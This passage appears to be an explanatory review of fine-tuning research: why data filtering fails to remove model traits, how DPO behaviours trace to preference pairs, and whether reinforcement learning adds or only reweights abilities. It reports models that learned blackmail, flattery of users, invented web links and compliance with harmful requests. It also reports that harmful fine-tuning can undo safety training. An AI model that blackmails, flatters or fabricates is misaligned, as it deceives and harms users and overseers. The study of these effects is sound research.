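Smoothing gives a similar explanation that doesn't involve characters. If no example covers date prompts, milder signs of the same habit in other replies determine how the model responds to them. Swapped replies train the model directly on what to do instead.

Google DeepMind began with seven hypotheses about why filtering fails. For date doubt and blackmail, the experiments weaken most of them.

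| Hypothesis | Evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining fixed the trait | Other teachers' replies removed it | Weakened |
| Gemini's prompts leave the behaviour open, or are themselves misleading (two hypotheses) | The trait also appeared with Olmo's prompts | Weakened |
| Subliminal learning | Teacher and student started from different parameters | Weakened |
| The examples identify a "Gemini" character known from pretraining | The three traits responded differently | Simple versions weakened |
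| The remaining replies contain milder forms of the trait | Dropping the obvious cases had little effect | Open |
| The remaining replies imply a character that has the trait | Dropping the obvious cases had little effect | Open |

Another experiment used a random mix of Gemini and Olmo replies as the fine-tuning examples. Doubt about the date rose smoothly with the share of Gemini replies, which Google DeepMind considers mild evidence for an inferred character. But a model that picked the most probable character should switch abruptly as that share rises. In the invented example, the probability of the date-doubting character jumps from 0.8 to 99.2 percent as the Gemini share goes from 40 to 60 percent. If characters are involved, the model must either blend them or treat each reply as much weaker evidence than the example assumes.

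Blackmail was less predictable, and fewer Gemini replies were enough to increase it. It rose when Gemini's replies were used for only the 89 prompts from a safety dataset that either model refused.

In *data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, Rosser and Lee found that filtering also fails for many other habits. They fine-tuned an Olmo 3 model on about 25,000 examples, used several methods to find the examples most responsible for a habit, and retrained without the top 10 or 25 percent. For most habits, this worked no better than removing examples at random. Only about 0.2 percent of the examples contained wording like "your feelings are valid", but removing 10 percent of the data did not make the model use such wording less often. Deleting every bold marker from the examples didn't reduce the share of answers with bold text either.

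Training on coding problems alone also produced most of these habits. Rosser and Lee therefore suspect that the model already associated the habits with assistants before fine-tuning, probably because its mid-training data included chat replies. If so, almost any assistant-like example could bring them out together.

Refusal was the exception. Coding examples did not produce it, removing the examples responsible reduced it, and adding them back restored it. Filtering also worked on a mix of 6,000 examples of risky financial advice and 6,000 ordinary chats. A model trained on the full mix gave misaligned answers 18.7 percent of the time. A judge model then chose 6,000 examples to remove, including 97 percent of the bad advice, and training on the rest reduced misaligned answers to zero.

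### Tracing behaviour to preference pairs

Bhalla and colleagues, mostly at the interpretability company Goodfire, wanted to predict what a model would learn from DPO before running the training. They studied Dolci, a public set of about 260,000 preference pairs used to train Olmo 3.

They passed both replies in each pair through the model and recorded which internal features became active. A feature scores +1 for a pair if it is active only in the preferred reply, −1 if only in the rejected one, and 0 otherwise. Suppose a feature linked to compliance is active only in the preferred reply in 60 percent of a group of similar pairs, and only in the rejected one in 20 percent. Its average score for the group is 0.40. If its average in the rest of the data is 0.05, the difference of 0.35 suggests that these pairs in particular teach compliance.

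These predictions accounted for about 90 percent of the variation in how much DPO changed different groups of features, and for 58 percent when the changes were tied to particular kinds of prompt. The researchers measured the changes on prompts from Dolci itself, so the figures are weak evidence of how well the predictions would work on prompts unlike the training data.

The method uncovered problems that also appeared in separate tests. Some Dolci pairs favour complying with a harmful request framed as fiction over refusing it, and DPO on Dolci made models comply with harmful requests more often. Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging* also describes a model that, after DPO, flattered users who asked nonsensical physics questions, invented web links on sensitive topics, and eagerly wrote stories in which characters pass gas in a pond and kill the fish. Ai2, the institute that develops Olmo,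 points out in a September 2026 post that few people would think to test for such stories. Goodfire could trace these behaviours to individual pairs because Ai2 publishes the data and the intermediate models.

For the weakened refusals, Bhalla and colleagues compared several fixes on four models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. The most consistent was reward shaping, which subtracts a penalty from a reply's reward:

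new reward = reward − λ × (score for the unwanted concept)

Suppose a complying reply has a reward 2 points higher than a refusal and a score for the unwanted concept 1 point higher. At β = 1, the best distribution multiplies the odds of complying by exp(2) = 7.4. Dropping the pair would leave those odds unchanged, while shaping with λ = 3 multiplies them by exp(−1) = 0.37. Shaping can therefore make a behaviour less likely than it was before fine-tuning. In the experiments, it usually increased refusals of harmful requests without increasing refusals of harmless ones, and it kept much of the improvement in general ability.

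The fixes worked less well for behaviours tied to narrow kinds of prompt. Of four such behaviours, only the invented links declined by a statistically significant amount, and they remained more common than before DPO. Filtering out the strange fan fiction did not stop DPO from making it more likely. The researchers found many more examples of it in the earlier supervised data, so other preference pairs may have strengthened a tendency the model already had.

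An experiment on OLMo 2 7B allows a closer comparison with the Gemini study. DPO had taught this model to comply with some harmful requests that it used to refuse. Goodfire's *probe based data attribution* used a simple classifier of the model's internal activity to find the preference pairs responsible. Removing those pairs reduced the behaviour by 63 percent, and swapping their preferred and rejected labels reduced it by 78 percent.

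In both studies, reversing examples did more than dropping them. The studies disagree on how well dropping works, and the models' starting points may explain much of the difference. OLMo 2 already refused these requests before DPO, so without the flagged pairs, DPO was less likely to change that. Gemini 3 Flash started as a pretrained model with no settled way of answering as an assistant. Once the date prompts were removed, its behaviour on them had to come from pretraining and the other 9,266 replies, all by the same teacher.

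The type of behaviour matters too, since refusal was also the one habit Rosser and Lee could filter out of supervised data. The fan fiction is closer to the Gemini case, because earlier training had already taught the habit the filter was meant to remove. Dropping and swapping the same set of replies at both stages of Olmo's training would help separate the effect of the training stage from the effect of the type of behaviour.

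## Whether fine-tuning can add abilities the base model lacks

Some of the habits that appear after fine-tuning were already present in the base model, and many researchers think the same is true of abilities such as solving mathematics problems. Their main argument rests on the formula for the best tuned distribution, which multiplies each reply's starting probability by a factor that depends on its reward. A reply with zero probability in the base model therefore still has zero probability after tuning. On this view, reinforcement learning only selects among replies that pretraining made possible. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a review that covers the dispute, cites a result by Davis and Recht that a family of reinforcement learning algorithms can make no progress if the base model never produces a correct answer.

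### Impossible and merely unlikely solutions

Taken literally, the argument never applies, because softmax gives every token some probability. Even a model that picked each token at random from a vocabulary of 100,000 would write a particular 500-token proof with a probability of 10⁻²⁵⁰⁰. The claim is testable only if it is about solutions too unlikely to turn up in any practical number of samples. The relevant quantity is then the total probability of all the replies that solve a problem.

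Reinforcement learning has difficulty with such solutions because it learns from the model's own samples. GRPO subtracts a group's average reward from the reward for each reply, so if every reply in the group is wrong, the results are all zero. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) points out that the problem then contributes nothing to the reward-driven part of training. If a model solves a problem 1 percent of the time, all eight replies in a group of eight will be wrong 92 percent of the time.

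Training on other problems can still make an unlikely solution likely enough to find. Suppose a hard problem takes three unusual steps, and the model takes each of them with a probability of 1 percent. It then solves the problem once in a million attempts, and 10,000 samples have only a 1 percent chance of including a solution. If some easier problems need just one of these steps each, training on them might raise the probability of each step to 50 percent. The model would then solve the hard problem 12.5 percent of the time, often enough for training to reinforce the solution directly. The training in this example only changes the probabilities of steps the model could already take, but it lets the model solve a problem that was practically impossible for it before.

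Supervised fine-tuning on another model's replies doesn't depend on sampling from the model being trained. If an example contains a token that the model gives a one-in-a-million probability, the loss still pushes up that token's logit with almost full strength. The argument therefore applies mainly to reinforcement learning.

### Measuring coverage with pass@k

Researchers test the claim with pass@k, the share of problems solved at least once in k attempts. If a model solves a problem with probability q per attempt, its chance of solving it at least once in k attempts is 1 − (1 − q)ᵏ. The same formula gives the chance of at least one bad reply among k replies.

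Suppose a base model solves each problem in a set 1 percent of the time, while a tuned version solves half of them 90 percent of the time and never solves the rest.

| Attempts per problem | Base model | Tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | 45.0% |
| 16 | 14.9% | 50.0% |
| 64 | 47.4% | 50.0% |
| 256 | 92.4% | 50.0% |

The base model overtakes the tuned one at 69 attempts. The tuned model is therefore the better choice for getting a single answer, and the base model is better when a program can check 256 answers.

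To reduce noise, researchers usually draw n samples, where n is at least k, and count the c correct ones. They then calculate the chance that a random choice of k of these samples includes a correct one:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. With two correct answers among ten samples, pass@3 is 1 − 56/120 = 0.53.

Lucky guesses can inflate the result. Answers in the AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the correct answer 64 percent of the time.

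### Base models with many attempts

The best-known evidence for the selection view comes from Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. They compared models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and questions about images, allowing up to 1,024 attempts per problem. The trained models did better with few attempts, but the starting models overtook them, usually within tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters scored about 9 points higher than its trained version when each had 128 attempts.

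The researchers also trained Qwen2.5-7B themselves on 2,000 mathematics problems and kept 821 others for testing.

| Training steps | Pass@1, training problems | Pass@256, training problems | Pass@1, test problems | Pass@256, test problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

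Most of the loss in coverage came late. In the first 150 steps, pass@1 on the test problems more than doubled, while pass@256 hardly changed. Over the next 300 steps, pass@1 rose by 16.4 points on the training problems but by only 3.2 on the test problems. Pass@256 on the test problems fell by 4.4 points. By then the model had gone through the training set about 29 times, at 128 problems per step, so some of the loss may come from repeating a small set of problems for too long.

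On the 30 AIME problems from 2024, the base model solved 23 at least once. The trained model solved 19 of those 23 and no others. On part of a programming benchmark, the trained model solved 20 problems, and the model it was trained from had solved all but one of them.

Guessing does not seem to explain the pattern. Yue and colleagues removed AIME problems that were easy to guess, then read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest of the rest. The base model had at least one sound derivation for five of six problems, excluding one unclear case, and the trained model had one for four of six. The programming results showed the same trend, and code rarely passes a full set of tests by luck. Raising the trained model's temperature until its output was as varied as the base model's did not close the gap.

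Later work has found similar results. *What Broke &amp; Why* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning raised the pass@1 of Qwen3-14B by 2.1 points but lowered its pass@64 from 66.7 to 63.3 percent. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 school-level problems that a small model got right only after training. The base model solved all 29 when given 64 attempts. However, these problems were fairly easy for the base model, which already solved them 23.5 percent of the time with a single sample.

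### Improving a base model without training

If reinforcement learning only makes likely solutions more likely, a better sampling method should be able to do the same. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, tested this with the power distribution, which raises the probability of each whole reply y to a power α and rescales:

p_power(y) = p(y)^α / (sum of p(y′)^α over all replies y′)

Sampling from the power distribution differs from lowering the temperature, which sharpens the probabilities one token at a time. Suppose a model can give four replies. One starts with the token "A" and has probability 0.40, and the other three start with "B" and have probability 0.20 each. Sampling at a temperature of 0.25 picks "A" with probability 0.40⁴ / (0.40⁴ + 0.60⁴) = 0.16. Sampling from the power distribution with α = 4 picks it with probability 0.40⁴ / (0.40⁴ + 3 × 0.20⁴) = 0.84. The power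 distribution thus favours tokens that lead to a highly probable complete reply, even if other tokens are more probable at that step.

Nobody can compute the sum over all replies, so Karan and Du approximate the distribution. Their program writes part of a reply, picks a random position, rewrites everything after it, and accepts or rejects the new version based on how probable the two versions are. It repeats this many times as the reply grows, generating about nine times as many tokens as ordinary sampling. *Power-SMC* (2026) describes a method that approximates the same distribution 7 to 40 times faster and about as accurately.

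The table shows Karan and Du's results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B on competition mathematics (MATH500), programming (HumanEval) and science questions (GPQA). The reinforcement learning used only mathematics problems.

| Method | MATH500 | HumanEval | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 49.6% | 32.9% | 27.8% |
| Base model, low temperature | 69.0% | 51.2% | 35.3% |
| Base model, power sampling | 74.8% | 57.3% | 38.9% |
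| Reinforcement learning | 78.5% | 53.7% | 39.9% |

On MATH500, power sampling gave 87 percent of the gain from reinforcement learning, although low temperature alone gave 67 percent. Power sampling also kept the base model's coverage at large k, which reinforcement learning did not.

The method did much worse on harder problems. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, tested it on 60 AIME problems and found no consistent gain over greedy decoding. On MATH500, in three models, it recovered only 18 to 27 percent of the gain from reinforcement learning. Part of the disagreement comes from the baseline, because Zhang and colleagues compared the method with sampling at a temperature of 0.6, which is already somewhat sharpened. The sampler may also work poorly on long answers, since the share of AIME replies without a final answer rose from 12.2 to 22.4 percent. A more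 exact sampler might do better, so the experiment doesn't rule out that the gain from reinforcement learning comes from sharpening.

Zhang and colleagues then looked for the tokens responsible. They ran Qwen3-4B-Base and its trained version on the same text. Where the two models' most probable next tokens differed, the researchers used the trained model's choice, and everywhere else they sampled from the base model. On 120 AIME problems, the trained model supplied only about 4 percent of the tokens, but this raised pass@1 from the base model's 10.0 percent to 18.4 percent, close to the trained model's 19.3 percent.

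Forcing the base model to begin with "Alright", as the trained model does, raised its score to 13.2 percent. Keeping that opening and using the base model's top choice wherever the two models differed gave 14.7 percent. Inserting "Wait" by a fixed rule, to imitate how the trained model checks its work, cut the score to 4.5 percent. Most of the benefit therefore came from choosing particular tokens in particular places, which neither using the base model's top choices nor copying a phrase reproduced.

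At k = 256, the base and trained models solved about the same share of problems, 61.6 and 61.4 percent, while the combination solved 67.5 percent. Its lead over the trained model was statistically significant, but its lead over the base model could be due to chance. The result shows that a trained model's choices can be more useful than its own pass@k suggests, though Zhang and colleagues caution that it doesn't show that reinforcement learning created new solutions.

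### When training extends coverage

Coverage doesn't always shrink. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-14B-Base on 48,000 mathematics problems. The model's pass@1024 fell on most mathematics tests but rose from 34.0 to 51.0 percent on BoxNet, a task the base model rarely solved. Adding 5,000 programming problems to the training set reversed the direction of the change on a coding benchmark. The researchers connect the BoxNet result with ProRL, a 2025 project in which Mingjie Liu and co-authors reported broader coverage after prolonged reinforcement learning, mostly where coverage had started low.

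Higher pass@k doesn't prove that a model has learned a new method, though. If a model uses the right method once in 10,000 attempts, its pass@1024 is about 10 percent. Raising that rate to once in 100 brings pass@1024 to almost 100 percent, even though the model could already use the method. Cheng and colleagues prove that reweighting a fixed set of strategies can either widen or narrow coverage, depending on whether training favours the rare strategies that the test problems need.

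They also compared the methods that the two models used on 240 questions, with 16 replies from each model per question. The trained model used an average of 2.66 methods per question, compared with 3.24 for the base model. But 12.7 percent of the trained model's replies used a method that appeared in none of the base model's 16 replies to the same question. In one programming problem, 11 of the 16 trained replies used binary search, while all 16 base replies compared every pair directly. Sixteen replies are too few to show that a method is new, because a method that the base model uses 5 percent of the time would be missing from all 16 replies 44 percent of the time.

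Results for agents give more support to the idea that fine-tuning can add abilities. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) found that the trained agent's lead over its base model grew, instead of disappearing, as both were allowed more attempts. The paper attributes this to reweighting too, mainly towards better ways of using the information that the agent retrieves. Reweighting can have this effect because improvements at each step compound over a long task. If a task has ten steps and the base model gets each right 30 percent of the time, it completes the task about six times in a million, and 256 attempts would almost certainly all fail. If training raises the rate to 80 percent per step, the agent completes the task about 11 percent of the time.

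Developers can also supply the missing solutions. Cai and colleagues used 256 samples per problem to find where a model's coverage ended. A teacher model then wrote solutions to 20 problems near that limit, and the model trained on these before further reinforcement learning. After three rounds, average pass@256 on three mathematics benchmarks was 9.8 points higher than for the base models, which had 7 or 8 billion parameters. With ordinary reinforcement learning, it was 0.5 points lower than for the base models. Because the teacher contributed new material, reinforcement learning alone can't explain the gain. Yue and colleagues also found that a model fine-tuned on long solutions by DeepSeek-R1 had clearly higher coverage than its base model at every k.

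Training a model on its own varied solutions can also slow the narrowing. In the experiments by RRV and colleagues, models that first trained on many different solutions of their own scored 2 to 7 points higher on pass@64 after reinforcement learning than models without this preparation. Huo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SPS*, attribute part of the narrowing to squeezing, in which penalties on unlikely replies push probability towards the most likely one. They alternate reinforcement learning with training on the model's own less likely replies. On one benchmark of 30 problems, this raised pass@128 to 63.3 percent, 10 points above ordinary GRPO, but that is a difference of only three problems. Both comparisons are with other models trained with reinforcement learning, so they don't show an improvement over the base model.

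Huo and colleagues also mention efforts to use language models to discover new theorems. A correct proof of an open problem would go beyond existing human text, but that alone wouldn't show that fine-tuning had added an ability, because base models also write sentences and arguments that appear nowhere in their training data. Before crediting fine-tuning, researchers would have to test the base model on the same problem, with the same tools and a similar number of attempts. They would also need specialists or a proof-checking program to verify the proof, because a plausible but wrong proof is much easier to produce than a correct one.

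### Whether fine-tuning removes abilities

The same question arises for abilities that developers want to remove. A model that refuses to give dangerous instructions may still be able to produce them. In experiments by Qi and colleagues, harmful fine-tuning undid Llama-2's safety training. The fine-tuning was too brief to teach the model much that it didn't know, which suggests that safety training had made harmful replies unlikely but left the underlying ability in place.

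A low pass@k doesn't prove that an ability is gone either. Yue's trained model no longer solved four AIME problems, but correct solutions may only have become very unlikely. A better test is how much data it takes to restore the ability. If a few examples are enough, fine-tuning had only suppressed it. If relearning takes as much data as it would for a model that never had it, the ability was probably gone. By this test, the unlearned model in Rathi and Radford's comparison had probably kept some of its medical knowledge.

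How much a rare ability matters also depends on how easily an attacker can recognise success. A program can test 10,000 attempts to break into a computer system, so even a tiny success rate may be enough, whereas testing 10,000 chemical recipes would take 10,000 experiments. A developer who samples one answer per question may therefore badly underestimate the risk of break-ins.

Attackers who can fine-tune a model can also make its rare successes common. In Yue's experiment, the base model's pass@256 on the training problems (67.2 percent) was a better guide to what reinforcement learning could bring out than its pass@1 (9.9 percent). A developer who plans to release a model's parameters can likewise use pass@k at large k as a rough forecast of what others could get from it. Training on a stronger model's solutions, or on tasks with many steps, can take the model beyond that forecast.
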